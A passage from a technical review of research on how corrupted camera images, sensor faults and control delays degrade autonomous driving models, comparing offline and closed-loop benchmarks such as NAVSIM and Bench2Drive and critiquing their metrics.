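Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) challenged the finding in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*. They repeated the first version of the experiment, reported in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), with different methods, and argued that averaging over a whole drive hides the errors that matter. If a car drives perfectly for 50 seconds and then steers off the road in the last three, its average error is small.

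The researchers retrained Autumn and Chauffeur for both the Donkey Car simulator and the physical car, then applied 18 corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich while the car was moving. The track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, and the car drove at up to 1.4 metres per second. The car left the track in all 72 corrupted laps, so the experiment can't rank the corruptions, but it does show that a physical car also fails under them.

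For each failure, the researchers looked only at the 63 frames from the three seconds before the car left the track. To find the correct steering angle for a frame, they searched the training data for the most similar image from the same part of the track and used the human driver's angle for that image.

In the simulator, this method missed two of 36 failures, while averages over the whole lap missed 20. The offline and closed-loop results agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. For the physical car, the paper reports 83% agreement for Autumn and 86% for Chauffeur, although its counts imply 81% for Chauffeur. Most of the disagreements on the physical car were false alarms on clean laps. In some of them, the network had only taken a different line from the human driver, for example by turning into a bend a few frames earlier.

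The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Stocco and colleagues show that the errors behind a failure are visible in individual images from the right three seconds of a drive, but they had to let the car drive off the track to identify those three seconds. The images also came from the failing drive, when the car was already out of position, and a recording of a careful human driver contains few such views. Their method is therefore good at explaining a failure after it happens, but it can't replace the drive.

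*Mind the Gap!* (2021), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, called offline testing ineffective for this purpose because nobody can predict how small individual errors will lead to a failure. Their later results don't solve that problem.

An offline test can identify perturbations that produce very large steering errors, which are likely to cause failures. It is much less reliable for perturbations, such as a slight image shift, that cause a small, steady steering bias. Rankings based on offline scores may therefore underestimate the harm from this family of perturbations, which did the most harm in both simulators.

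Better measures of offline error could narrow the gap. Two studies compared several measures with closed-loop driving, using more complex models that plan a path through traffic. One of them, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), covers eight planning methods. The distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no clear relation to driving quality (the rank correlation was −0.36, which could easily be chance). A composite score that also accounts for safety and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving quality.

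Progress along the route predicted driving quality better on its own (0.83) than avoiding collisions did (0.45), partly because nearly all the methods already had almost perfect collision scores. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* proposes an offline measure that had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score in simulation, 0.08 above the best earlier measure. Neither study compares perturbations with each other, so it remains unclear whether these measures would correctly rank noise, colour changes and shifted images.

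## Driving planners and vision-language models on corrupted recordings

DAVE-2 outputs steering and throttle for the current moment only. Newer end-to-end models, called *planners*, output a path for the next few seconds. Many planners interpret the camera images with a vision-language model, a large network trained on both images and text. Engineers call this combination a vision-language-action model. Researchers test planners mainly offline, by corrupting the images of recorded drives and scoring the planned path. The most harmful corruption differs between planners, but it is most often snow. Some planners look robust only because they make little use of their cameras.

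### How NAVSIM scores a plan

In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran planners from several research groups on the same 12,146 scenes and corrupted the images with the same software. The scenes come from NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recordings of real drives. In each scene, the planner typically receives camera images, the car's own motion and a navigation command, and outputs a path for the next four seconds. The evaluation software then moves a simulated car along that path, while other road users follow their recorded movements whatever the car does.

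The result is the PDM Score, or PDMS, which runs from 0 to 100:

PDMS = 100 · NC · DAC · (5 · EP + 5 · TTC + 2 · C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying within the drivable area. EP is progress along the route, TTC is the safety margin before a possible collision, and C is comfort. Each term is at most 1. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and is otherwise faultless scores 100 · (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 91.7. If the car drove more cautiously and made only 50% of the possible progress, it would score 79.2. If it left the road, DAC would be 0, making the whole score 0.

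A small change in the path can therefore make a planner fail a scene. When Fu and colleagues ran one planner six times on clean images, its best and worst plans scored at least 50 points apart in 143 scenes, although they never differed by more than a metre. Averaging over thousands of scenes removes most of this effect. For each of five planners, the average scores from repeated runs were within 0.2 points of each other, so smaller differences mean little.

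The measure of harm is the *drop*, a planner's score on clean scenes minus its score on corrupted versions of the same scenes. For a planner that scores about 90, a one-point drop is equivalent to roughly 130 more scenes scoring zero, though slower progress in many scenes can produce the same drop.

### The worst corruption for each planner

The shared software applies nine corruptions to every image a planner reads: Gaussian blur, motion blur, Gaussian noise, heavy JPEG compression, dimming to half brightness, fog, rain, snow and overexposure. The table shows the results for seven planners, with drops measured in points.

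| Planner | Clean score | Most harmful | Score under it | Drop | Second most harmful | Least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 89.48 | Snow | 56.87 | 32.61 | Fog (30.26) | Noise (2.49) |
| WAM-Flow | 90.35 | Snow | 78.28 | 12.07 | Fog (7.78) | Noise (1.00) |
| NoRD | 85.80 | Fog | 79.87 | 5.93 | Snow (5.81) | Noise (0.36) |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.91 | Snow | 85.09 | 5.82 | Fog (2.21) | Overexposure (0.27) |
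| ReCogDrive-2B | 90.71 | Snow | 84.94 | 5.77 | Blur (3.37) | Dimming (0.53) |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.50 | JPEG compression | 86.54 | 3.96 | Blur (2.29) | Overexposure (0.21) |
| OneVL | 88.93 | Snow | 86.13 | 2.80 | Fog (2.74) | Motion blur (0.44) |

Snow is the worst corruption for five of the seven planners, although it is practically tied with fog for OneVL and NoRD. The median drop across the seven is 5.8 points in snow, 2.7 in fog, 2.1 under blur, 0.8 under both noise and dimming, and 0.6 under overexposure.

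Noise ranks low in harm here, as it does in the closed-loop tests of DAVE-2 but not in the tests of segmentation networks. The reason may be the same as for DAVE-2, since a planner also reduces the whole image to one short output. But the noise here is fairly mild, with a standard deviation of 25 brightness levels out of 255.

AutoVLA loses far more than the others, and two features of its design may explain why. It reads four successive frames from each of three cameras, all corrupted, while ReCogDrive and WAM-Flow read a single front image. It also builds its path from a fixed list of possible movements, whereas ReCogDrive's diffusion planner starts from a random path and refines it in several steps.

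Fu and colleagues tested how much the output stage matters by varying it in a ReCogDrive-type planner and keeping the rest the same. With a fixed list of movements, the clean score fell by 13.5 points and the drop under blur grew by 23.3 points. This shows that a planner's robustness doesn't depend only on the part that reads images. It doesn't prove that the fixed list makes AutoVLA weak in snow, because the comparison covers only blur and uses a different model.

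Nobody has explained why JPEG compression harms Qwen-Drive so much. The weakness was already there before the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a planner tries out paths and learns from their scores. Three planners each did worst under the same corruption before and after this stage: Qwen-Drive under compression, NoRD in fog and ReCogDrive-2B in snow. Their weaknesses remained even though the stage raised their clean scores by 2.5 to 9 points.

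The table shows each corruption at only one strength, and the nine may not be equally severe. ReCogDrive-8B lost 0.25 points under blur with a radius of 2 pixels, 1.67 with a radius of 4 (the strength used in the main test) and 4.41 with a radius of 6. A somewhat stronger blur might have lowered the score more than snow did.

### The gray-image control

A small drop in score can mean that a planner handles bad images well or that it hardly uses them. To tell these apart, Fu and colleagues replaced every camera image with a uniform gray one and measured how many points each planner lost. DriveBase+, the strongest planner they built, fell from 91.27 to 52.97. It still scored that high because it received the car's motion and the navigation command, and continuing as before is often enough on an empty road.

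NoRD's results show why the gray-image control is needed. Before reinforcement learning, the planner lost only 18.6 of its 76.6 points on gray images, so it kept three quarters of its score with no view of the road. Without that control, its losses of less than 1.5 points under seven of the nine corruptions would make it look like one of the most robust planners in the study. Reinforcement learning raised its clean score to 85.8, its loss on gray images to about 36 points, and its average drop in bad weather and light from 2.1 to 3.5. The planner drove better because it relied more on its camera, which also made it more vulnerable to corrupted images.

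The loss on gray images rose after reinforcement learning in all seven pairs of planners that the team compared, though by different amounts. Where it rose more, the drop under corruption also tended to grow more (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94).

AutoVLA loses between 43 and 50 points on the control's gray images and 33 points with the snow filter, so its loss in snow is at least two thirds of its loss with no image at all. For DriveBase+, the fraction is about a seventh.

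Older tests on nuScenes are especially prone to this problem. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) describes a model that plans without camera images, using only the car's own motion. It matched the best planners of the time on the benchmark's usual measures, distance from the human driver's path and collision rate, so these measures may barely reflect the information lost when an image is corrupted.

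### What training on blur and dimming changes

Fu and colleagues also tested whether planners can learn to handle corrupted images. They trained a planner to imitate human drivers on equal shares of clean, blurred and dimmed images. Its score fell by an average of 0.38 points under blur and dimming, compared with 2.20 for a planner trained only on clean images, and its score on clean images was no worse.

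The benefit hardly extended to other kinds of damage. In one training run, the average drop under motion blur, JPEG compression and noise shrank by 0.61 points, but almost all of that improvement was under motion blur, which resembles the blur in the training images. Reinforcement learning on clean images then partly undid the training, increasing the drop under blur and dimming by 0.46 points. Under blur, the planner made slightly more progress and kept a smaller safety margin.

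DriveBase+ combines this training with a larger vision-language model, which the team also fine-tuned on the corrupted images. It loses 0.39 points under blur, 0.24 under dimming and 0.84 under JPEG compression. In snow it still loses 5.25 points, only slightly less than ReCogDrive-8B's 5.82. Training a planner against blur and darkness may therefore leave snow as its worst weakness, even if another corruption did more harm before.

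### Other tests on recordings

Que and Yao's *When Does Corruption Break the Plan?*, due at a computer vision conference in 2027, presents DriveDegrade, a benchmark for planners that use only cameras. Fu and colleagues say that DriveDegrade and ImageNet-C guided their choice of the five corruptions in their main test. They chose blur, dimming, motion blur, JPEG compression and noise partly because DriveDegrade had found such families the most damaging to planning. In their own results, snow and fog harmed most planners more than any of these five did. The two benchmarks cover different planners, and a difference in filter strength could alone reverse the order.

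Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, tested six corruptions on 5,689 nuScenes frames at three severity levels. They measured the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's over three seconds, and the share of planned paths that hit something. The table shows the worst corruption for each planner by each measure.

| Planner | Path error, clean | Path error, worst corruption | Collision rate, clean | Collision rate, worst corruption |
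|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m | Motion blur, 1.18 m | 0.13% | Motion blur, 1.18% |
| VAD | 0.72 m | Snow, 1.11 m | 0.22% | Snow, 0.89% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m | Snow, 0.86 m | 0.29% | Darkness, 0.50% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m | All six, 1.08 to 1.10 m | 0.58% | None above the clean rate |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 m | Darkness, 0.65 m | 0.18% | Darkness, 0.31% |
| RoboDriveVLM, with LiDAR and radar | 0.39 m | Darkness, 0.57 m | 0.14% | Darkness, 0.25% |

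UniAD and VAD have no language model. The other four planners all use the same vision-language model, because the team rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from their published descriptions. Snow raised path error by 0.39 metres for VAD and 0.06 metres for the camera-only RoboDriveVLM, although both received the same filtered images. Darkness was the worst corruption even for the version with LiDAR, which is odd because the darkness test was the only one in which the team left the LiDAR data intact.

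Liao and colleagues conclude that planners with a language model are more robust, mainly because UniAD's collision rate rose ninefold under motion blur. Comparing planners by this ratio makes those that already do badly on clean images look better. OpenEMMA's collision rate didn't rise at all, but on clean images it was already slightly higher than UniAD's in fog. The counts behind these rates are also small. A rate of 0.13% is about seven frames, and the camera-only planner's increase in darkness is about seven more.

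A third comparison, *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), also supports ranking snow high. It tested six models in fog, snow and changed brightness, and snow caused the largest average loss. The study proposes a method that adjusts a model while it drives. On average, the method recovered 58% of the lost path accuracy in the strongest fog and 26% in snow.

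Two planners can also fail in opposite ways under the same fault. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports that when cameras stop working, UniAD detects nothing, while ST-P3 detects objects that aren't there. The first failure could make a car drive into an obstacle and the second could make it brake unnecessarily, so a single score for camera failure would combine two different dangers.

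### Damage over a hazard and beside it

All these filters cover the whole image, but dirt and glare often spoil only part of it. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) varied where the damage falls. They selected 691 nuScenes scenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist on the car's path, no more than 35 metres ahead, and calculated where this hazard appeared in the front camera's image. Then they placed glare or a dark, blurred patch imitating dirt either directly over the hazard or at the same height on the far side of the image. Both placements obscure about the same amount of the image, but only the first hides the hazard.

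To count collisions, they compared the planned path with the hazards' actual positions over the next five seconds. The table shows the change in collision rate, in percentage points, for two vision-language-action models. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Condition | AutoVLA (clean rate 16.1%) | Qwen-Drive (clean rate 2.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt over the hazard | +4.8* | +0.6 |
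| Dirt elsewhere | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Moderate glare over the hazard | +3.8* | not reported |
| Moderate glare elsewhere | −0.4 | +2.8* |
| Strong glare over the hazard | +4.8* | +0.7 |
| Strong glare over the hazard, latest frame only | +0.4 | not reported |
| Fog | +4.1* | +8.7* |
| Rain | +0.4 | not reported |

The effect of image damage on AutoVLA depended almost entirely on its position. A patch of dirt over the hazard caused 39 new collisions and prevented six. The same patch elsewhere had no measurable effect, and neither did rain over the entire image. In 36 of the 39 new collisions, the car would have travelled farther than with a clear view, by more than five metres on average, so AutoVLA evidently plans as if the hidden part of the road were empty.

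Qwen-Drive responded more cautiously. With dirt over the hazard, its plan covered 1.1 metres less in five seconds, and its collision rate hardly changed. In fog, however, it didn't slow down. Moderate glare on the far side of the image from the hazard raised its collision rate significantly, an exception to the paper's general conclusion that damage away from the hazard is harmless.

The researchers repeated part of the test on 599 other scenes from day, night and rain recordings. Dirt over the hazard raised AutoVLA's collision rate from 19.8% to 25.6% and Qwen-Drive's from 5.2% to 13.4%, so Qwen-Drive's cautious driving didn't protect it in these scenes. Fog had no significant effect on either planner. The evidence that hiding a hazard causes collisions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that fog does.

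In 1,040 night scenes, moving the dirt from the side of the image onto the hazard also raised the collision rate, by 4.4 percentage points for AutoVLA and 9.0 for Qwen-Drive. In 186 real rain scenes, both planners changed how far they planned to drive, but the collision rates didn't change significantly.

Earlier images can make up for much of the damage. When strong glare covered the hazard only in the latest of AutoVLA's four frames, the collision rate stayed close to normal. Guo and Song used this finding to design a repair that fills damaged areas from the last clean frame, or uses that whole frame if the damage is large. On 600 scenes with dirt over the hazard, the repair reduced AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0% to 16.0%, about the rate without dirt. Like the repair module for overhead maps, it can't reveal a hazard that wasn't visible in the earlier frame.

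Stored images can help in a similar way. *PriorEye* (2026) describes a planner that retrieves visual information about its location from a memory that a dirty or broken camera can't affect. Camera corruptions reduced its performance by an average of 13.9%, compared with 20.6% for the same kind of planner without the memory. Such a memory can supply the layout of a junction, but it can't show whether a pedestrian is crossing now.

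The size of the effect in *Hidden Hazards* should be interpreted with some caution. The patch of dirt covered about a third of the image, far more than a few specks of mud would. AutoVLA also collided in 16% of scenes with clear images, while the human driver never did. Usually, AutoVLA kept its speed and hit a stationary car that the human driver had stopped behind. The median time of first contact in these collisions was 4.5 seconds. Within the first three seconds, AutoVLA's collision rate was only 0.6%, and dirt over the hazard didn't raise it significantly. A real car makes a new plan many times in 4.5 seconds, which would prevent some of the collisions if the hazard came back into view, but not if the dirt kept covering it.

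### Answers without a picture

Some developers also want vision-language models to explain a traffic scene or recommend an action in words. The team that built RoboBEV tested this use with a benchmark called DriveBench, described in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025). They asked 12 models how other road users in nuScenes images were moving, what those road users would probably do next, what the car should do, and what it would do. The models answered with clean images, with images corrupted in 15 ways, and with no image. A language model then graded the answers from 0 to 100.

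Corrupting the images barely changed most of the scores. GPT-4o, the strongest model on planning questions, scored 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 on average with corrupted ones, and 73.2 with no image. On questions about what other road users were doing, it did slightly better with no image than with a clean one.

Human participants answered a sample of the multiple-choice questions. Their score on questions about what the car would do fell from 69.5 to 54.1 when the images were corrupted, while GPT-4o's score on this type of question fell by only one point. The absolute scores of people and models aren't comparable, because the grading rewards explanations and the human participants gave none.

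The table shows the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about what other road users were doing. There were three options, so random guessing would give about 33%. This percentage does not measure the quality of the explanation.

| Model | Clean image | No image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0 | 56.5 |
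| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

The first four models do well above chance without seeing anything because the question contains clues. It names the camera and gives the object's position in the image, and an object near the middle of the front camera's view is probably a vehicle going straight ahead. In the dataset that DriveBench draws on, "going ahead" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own movement. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for their benchmark, but a model can still default to "going ahead", as LLaVA-1.5 did under every corruption.

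For these models, a stable score is not evidence that they can interpret images degraded by snow or blur. DriveBench is also unsuitable for ranking corruptions, since the small differences in score between them may be unrelated to the images. The last three models in the table did need the images, so not all vision-language models have this problem. All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

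In another experiment, the team mentioned the corruption in the question, for example by asking about the important objects "in the snowy day". Most models then gave fewer correct answers, partly because they replied that the image was too poor to tell, which the benchmark counts as wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 percentage points in snow and 13 in darkness. In a level 2 car, saying that the image is too poor could be the most useful reply because it gives the system a reason to alert the driver, but the models seldom gave it unless the question mentioned the corruption.

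### What a recording cannot show

The main advantage of corrupted recordings is that they allow an exact comparison, since only the planner's input images change. A real drive in rain also differs from a dry one in its traffic and route. *The Constant Eye* (2026) applies the same idea to larger changes in appearance, using an image generator to repaint NAVSIM scenes while leaving the road layout almost unchanged.

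As is usual in offline tests, errors don't carry over from one scene to the next, so a small, steady bias that would gradually take a car out of its lane may not lower a planner's score.

Testing on recordings can also exaggerate the danger. NAVSIM commits the car to one plan for four seconds, and the recorded traffic doesn't react. A car behind may therefore hit the simulated car when a real driver would have braked, although the score is meant to count only collisions that are the planner's fault. A closed-loop benchmark such as Bench2Drive-Robust lets the planner correct itself and other traffic respond to it.

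PDMS also penalizes caution. A planner that slows down because it can't see much loses points for progress, and one that keeps driving too fast loses points for its safety margin. Two planners whose scores fall equally in fog could therefore pose very different risks. Separate figures for collisions, road departures and progress under each corruption would distinguish them, but the averages in the main comparison don't.

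Finally, none of these scores accounts for the driver. A level 2 system that produces a bad path but warns the driver two seconds beforehand may be safer than one that produces a slightly better path without warning. A benchmark that scores only the path would rank the first system lower.

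## Complete driving models in the CARLA simulator

In closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, a model's errors can build up and other traffic can respond to them, which can't happen with recordings. Only a few of these tests compare clean and damaged images. Those few show that heavy pixel noise causes complete driving models to have many more collisions, although DAVE-2 mostly withstood such noise when it only had to follow a road. They don't show whether noise does more harm in traffic than snow, odd colours or a shifted image.

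### How Bench2Drive scores a drive

Most of this work uses Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes. Each route contains one awkward situation, such as a car cutting in or an obstacle blocking the lane, and some routes have rendered fog or rain. The routes are about 150 metres long, according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), so a car travelling at 5 metres a second finishes one in about half a minute.

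The *driving score* multiplies the distance covered by a penalty for every infraction, then averages over the routes:

driving score = (1/N) · Σ Rᵢ · Π pⱼ^nᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of routes, Rᵢ is the percentage of route i that the car completed, nᵢⱼ is the number of infractions of type j on that route, and pⱼ is the penalty factor for that type. In CARLA's standard scheme, the factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes a route scores 60 if it hits one vehicle and 36 if it hits two. A car that stops halfway without an infraction scores 50.

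The success rate is stricter. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines it as the share of routes that the car completes without any infraction, so none of these three cars would count as a success.

Scores on clean images are now close to the maximum. *ROSE-Drive* (2026), which adds run-time software to existing driving models, reports a score of 97.71. The models in the perturbation experiments are weaker, and some drive badly even with clean images.

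### Five models under heavy noise

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* includes a small closed-loop experiment alongside its tests on recordings. Five models drove the same ten Bench2Drive routes with clean images and with Gaussian noise at severity level 5. Jia, You and colleagues (2025) had chosen these routes in *DriveTransformer*, one for each scenario category, as a substitute that needs less computing than the full set.

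| Model | Driving score, clean | Driving score, noise | Successful routes, clean | Successful routes, noise | Routes with a collision, clean | Routes with a collision, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.00 | 68.63 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.57 | 40.56 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.42 | 50.01 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| DriveTransformer | 55.34 | 38.74 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
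| TCP-traj | 54.56 | 52.14 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 |

Across all five models, the noise raised the number of drives with a collision from 18 to 33 out of 50 and lowered the driving score by an average of 21 points, a large effect even for such a small test. The differences between models are much less certain, because a single collision with a vehicle on an otherwise perfect route lowers a ten-route average by 4 points, which is more than TCP-traj lost under the noise.

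The closed-loop test may also have used much stronger noise. At level 5 of the ImageNet-C scale, the noise has a standard deviation of about 97 brightness levels out of 255. Fu and colleagues used 25 in their tests on recordings, where the median planner lost only 0.8 points. If the closed-loop test followed the ImageNet-C scale, its noise was nearly four times as strong, which alone might explain the difference in results.

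This closed-loop comparison tested only noise. In the same study's tests on recordings, level 5 noise raised UniAD's path error to 1.38 metres, and snow raised it to 1.18 metres. SparseDrive's error was higher in snow (0.85 metres) than under noise (0.78 metres). These figures do not reliably show whether noise or snow would cause more crashes in traffic.

The study's proposed remedy, which adjusts a small part of the network during the drive, recovered 4 to 9 points per model. With it, TransFuser++ collided on four noisy routes instead of seven, while SparseDriveV2 still collided on eight. Where the team tried several configurations, it reported the one with the best driving score, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. TCP-traj scored higher on noisy images with the remedy than it had on clean images, which looks like luck.

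### A car that ignores its cameras

In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested a very simple car on the same ten routes. It used no camera or other sensor to detect its surroundings, drove at a constant 5 metres a second and steered towards the next point on the planned route. It scored 48.57 and succeeded on two of the routes.

With noisy images, DriveTransformer and SparseDriveV2 scored 8 to 10 points lower than this blind car, and TransFuser++ and TCP-traj scored only slightly higher. A badly corrupted image may be worse than no image, presumably because the model acts on things that aren't there or drives faster than it should. But two different teams ran these tests, and two extra collisions would account for most of the gap.

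TCP-traj's loss was small, but its score on clean images was only 6 points higher than the blind car's, so it had little room to drop. The gray-image control revealed the same weakness in planners tested on recordings.

Part of the driving may not come from the model. Bench2Drive's default controller, which turns the model's path into steering, calculates one angle towards a point on that path and another towards a point on the planned route. It uses the route angle when that angle is smaller or when the car is far off its path. In some scenarios, it used the route angle in more than half of all frames. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues disabled use of the route angle, UniAD's score on the ten routes fell from 53.42 to 19.76 and its successes fell from three to none, while VAD's score hardly changed.

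This is a serious flaw in a perturbation test, because the controller can correct the steering error that a damaged image caused. It affects only models that pass their planned path to the default controller. Of the eight models in the critique's main comparison, UniAD and VAD do this. SparseDriveV2 and SimLingo do not, so their losses under noise are probably genuine. They scored 87.17 and 87.68 on all 220 routes, fairly close to their clean scores on the ten-route set, which suggests that the smaller set is not wildly unrepresentative. The critique did not examine DriveTransformer or TCP-traj.

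A "clean" run can also contain a disturbance. UniAD was trained with route points typically 5 metres ahead of the car, but the benchmark supplies points typically 65 metres ahead and sometimes behind the car. Correcting this mismatch, with the steering override still off, raised UniAD's score by 6 points and VAD's by 7.

Bench2Drive's separate comfort score is its least trustworthy measure. The benchmark divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and turning all stay within fixed limits. A stopped car always passes, but a moving car nearly always fails because of errors in the code. The code assumes ten samples a second when CARLA records twenty, which doubles the calculated jerk, and it compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians.

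Across eight models, comfort scores correlated at 0.97 with the time spent standing still. UniAD stood still 46% of the time and scored 39 for comfort, while SparseDriveV2 stood still 7% of the time and scored 8. After Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fixed the errors and scored each stretch of road instead of each second, the correlation fell to 0.06.

If fog made a car stop and stay stopped, its comfort score would rise but its driving score would not, because a stationary car completes no more of its route. The driving score still ranks a car that stops halfway above one that finishes after two collisions. That is reasonable on a test track, but a level 2 car that stops in a motorway lane for no visible reason is a hazard, and the score doesn't reflect this unless something in the simulation hits the car.

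### Broken cameras, wrong positions and late commands

Faults other than damaged images can also impair a complete driving model. Bench2Drive-Robust, as Guo and Song describe it, covers camera stream failures, errors in the car's estimate of its own state (such as its position and speed) and control delays. Other experiments indicate how large the effects of these faults can be, and they don't show that image faults always do the most harm.

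Delay can severely impair driving. *SWIFT* (2026) tested one model on 660 drives at each of three delays. The car kept its previous throttle, brake and steering settings until a new command took effect.

| Delay | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 75.62 |
| 500 milliseconds | 50.24 |
| 1,000 milliseconds | 11.32 |

At the longest delay, the success rate was 0.91%, or six drives. A car at 36 km/h travels 10 metres during a one-second delay, so a command to brake for a pedestrian 10 metres ahead arrives when the car has already reached the pedestrian. A one-second delay is plausible. *SWIFT* splits its model into a fast part and a slow part because the slow part takes 941.5 milliseconds to update its picture of the scene.

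Increasing the delay from 100 milliseconds to one second lowered this model's score by 64 points, more than severe noise lowered the score of any of the five models above. A half-second delay lowered it by 25 points, about as much as noise lowered TransFuser++'s score. Delay and noise strength can't be measured on a common scale, so which fault looks worse depends largely on how much of each the experimenters added.

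Some camera faults also act as delays. If the video freezes for half a second and the software keeps using the last image, the model steers by a view up to half a second old. A frozen picture is harder to detect than a black one because it looks sharp.

The figures for errors in the car's estimate of its own state come from recordings rather than the simulator. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* gave six planners false positions and headings and blurred their images at the same time. At the mildest level, with a typical position error of 20 centimetres and a heading error of half a degree, UniAD's path error was 1.62 metres, more than under the heaviest noise. At level 5, with errors of 4 metres and 10 degrees, it reached 4.05 metres.

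The blur makes this hard to interpret, since motion blur was also UniAD's worst corruption in the tests by Liao and colleagues. At level 3, the combination did more harm than snow to UniAD, SparseDrive and DistillDrive, but less to ST-P3, whose path error was 3.94 metres under the combination and 7.69 metres in snow.

### Faults across the image and in one part of it

Tests on Longest6, another set of CARLA routes, give some idea of how the type of image damage changes the type of accident. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used the 36 routes to test models with damaged camera images, damaged LiDAR data or both. The eight camera faults include low light, motion blur, local overexposure, mud on the lens and a shift in colour.

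TransFuser, which combines camera and LiDAR data, scored 32.1 with camera faults, 36.4 with LiDAR faults and 24.5 with both. The scores had standard deviations of about 7 points over three runs, so the difference between camera and LiDAR faults is too small to rely on. A camera-only model scored 18.4. It completed 73% of its routes on average, so it mostly kept driving with damaged images and collected penalties, which is worse for a driver than an early stop with a warning.

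These scores combine all eight faults, so they can't be used to rank individual faults. But in replays of individual routes, Tao and colleagues saw that low light and motion blur, which affect the whole image, made TransFuser leave the road, while a fault that hid one part of the view led to collisions. In one low-light drive, the model treated the gravel beside a bend as road and drove onto it. This pattern fits the results from *Hidden Hazards*, where dirt raised AutoVLA's collision rate only when it covered the hazard. However, Tao and colleagues based the pattern on examples rather than counts.

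The paper's model estimates how reliable each part of the image is and gives less weight to the damaged parts. It scored 42.6 with camera faults, 10.5 points more than TransFuser. Part of that benefit depends on having LiDAR as a backup, which a car with only cameras lacks.

A colour shift raised the model's estimated uncertainty to only 1.1 times its value on clean images, compared with 37.5 times for a complete loss of the camera signal. The small rise could mean that the shift was harmless, or that the model failed to detect a harmful change. Tao and colleagues say that only separate closed-loop tests of each fault would show which is true. These colour shifts were also mild, whereas stronger ones made DAVE-2 fail often.

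*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) adds glare, random brightness changes, blocked regions and colour fringes to the image faults researchers have tested in CARLA. It covers three simple tasks (a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road) and mainly compares ways of coping with bad images. The simulated glare whitens the entire frame, so it resembles a lost image more than low sun over a road.

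### Noise in traffic and on an empty road

Noise harmed the complete driving models more than it harmed DAVE-2, the simple lane-keeping network. In the tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, DAVE-2 completed 92 of 100 drives under Gaussian noise. The five complete models succeeded on 22 of 50 drives with clean images and on 12 of 50 with noise.

Severity explains some of this, because the DAVE-2 drives covered five levels and the other drives only the strongest. The tasks also differed, since DAVE-2 had no traffic to hit, whereas most of the measured harm to the complete models came from collisions. Avoiding a collision requires detecting the other vehicle, and noise is among the worst corruptions for networks that detect objects or label pixels. Small random steering errors tend to cancel out as the car moves, but failing to detect a vehicle can lead directly to a collision. Heavy noise may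 therefore threaten braking much more than lane centring. Counting road departures and collisions separately, for the same models at several noise levels, would test this.

These traffic experiments include no separate scores for changes of geometry or colour, the two families that did DAVE-2 the most harm on average, or for snow and fog filters or patterns drawn over the image. Bench2Drive in its standard form would also be a poor test of a misaligned camera, because its route points come from a map and do not move when the image shifts. A shifted image gives the model a steady steering bias. A controller that steers towards the route points could correct this bias and hide the fault, whereas a car that keeps its lane by camera alone has no such correction.

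## Artificial weather compared with real bad weather

Nearly all the fog and snow in these experiments was added to clear images by software. The results matter on the road only if models that fail on artificial weather also fail in real weather. For segmentation, the evidence that they do is good for snow and poor for fog. Photographs of real conditions also show that night is harder for models than any of the daytime weather, which the most common set of filters can't reveal.

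### Fog over the image and fog in the scene

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested the segmentation network SegFormer on both rendered weather and filtered images. Virtual KITTI has six versions of each street scene, so the team could use the same scene for both tests. They then retrained the network for one pass on images of a different scene, altered by the filters at full strength, and tested it again. The table gives the average IoU.

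| Version of the scene | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.663 | 0.718 |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 |
| Morning | 0.667 | 0.709 |
| Overcast | 0.669 | 0.707 |
| Sunset | 0.685 | 0.748 |

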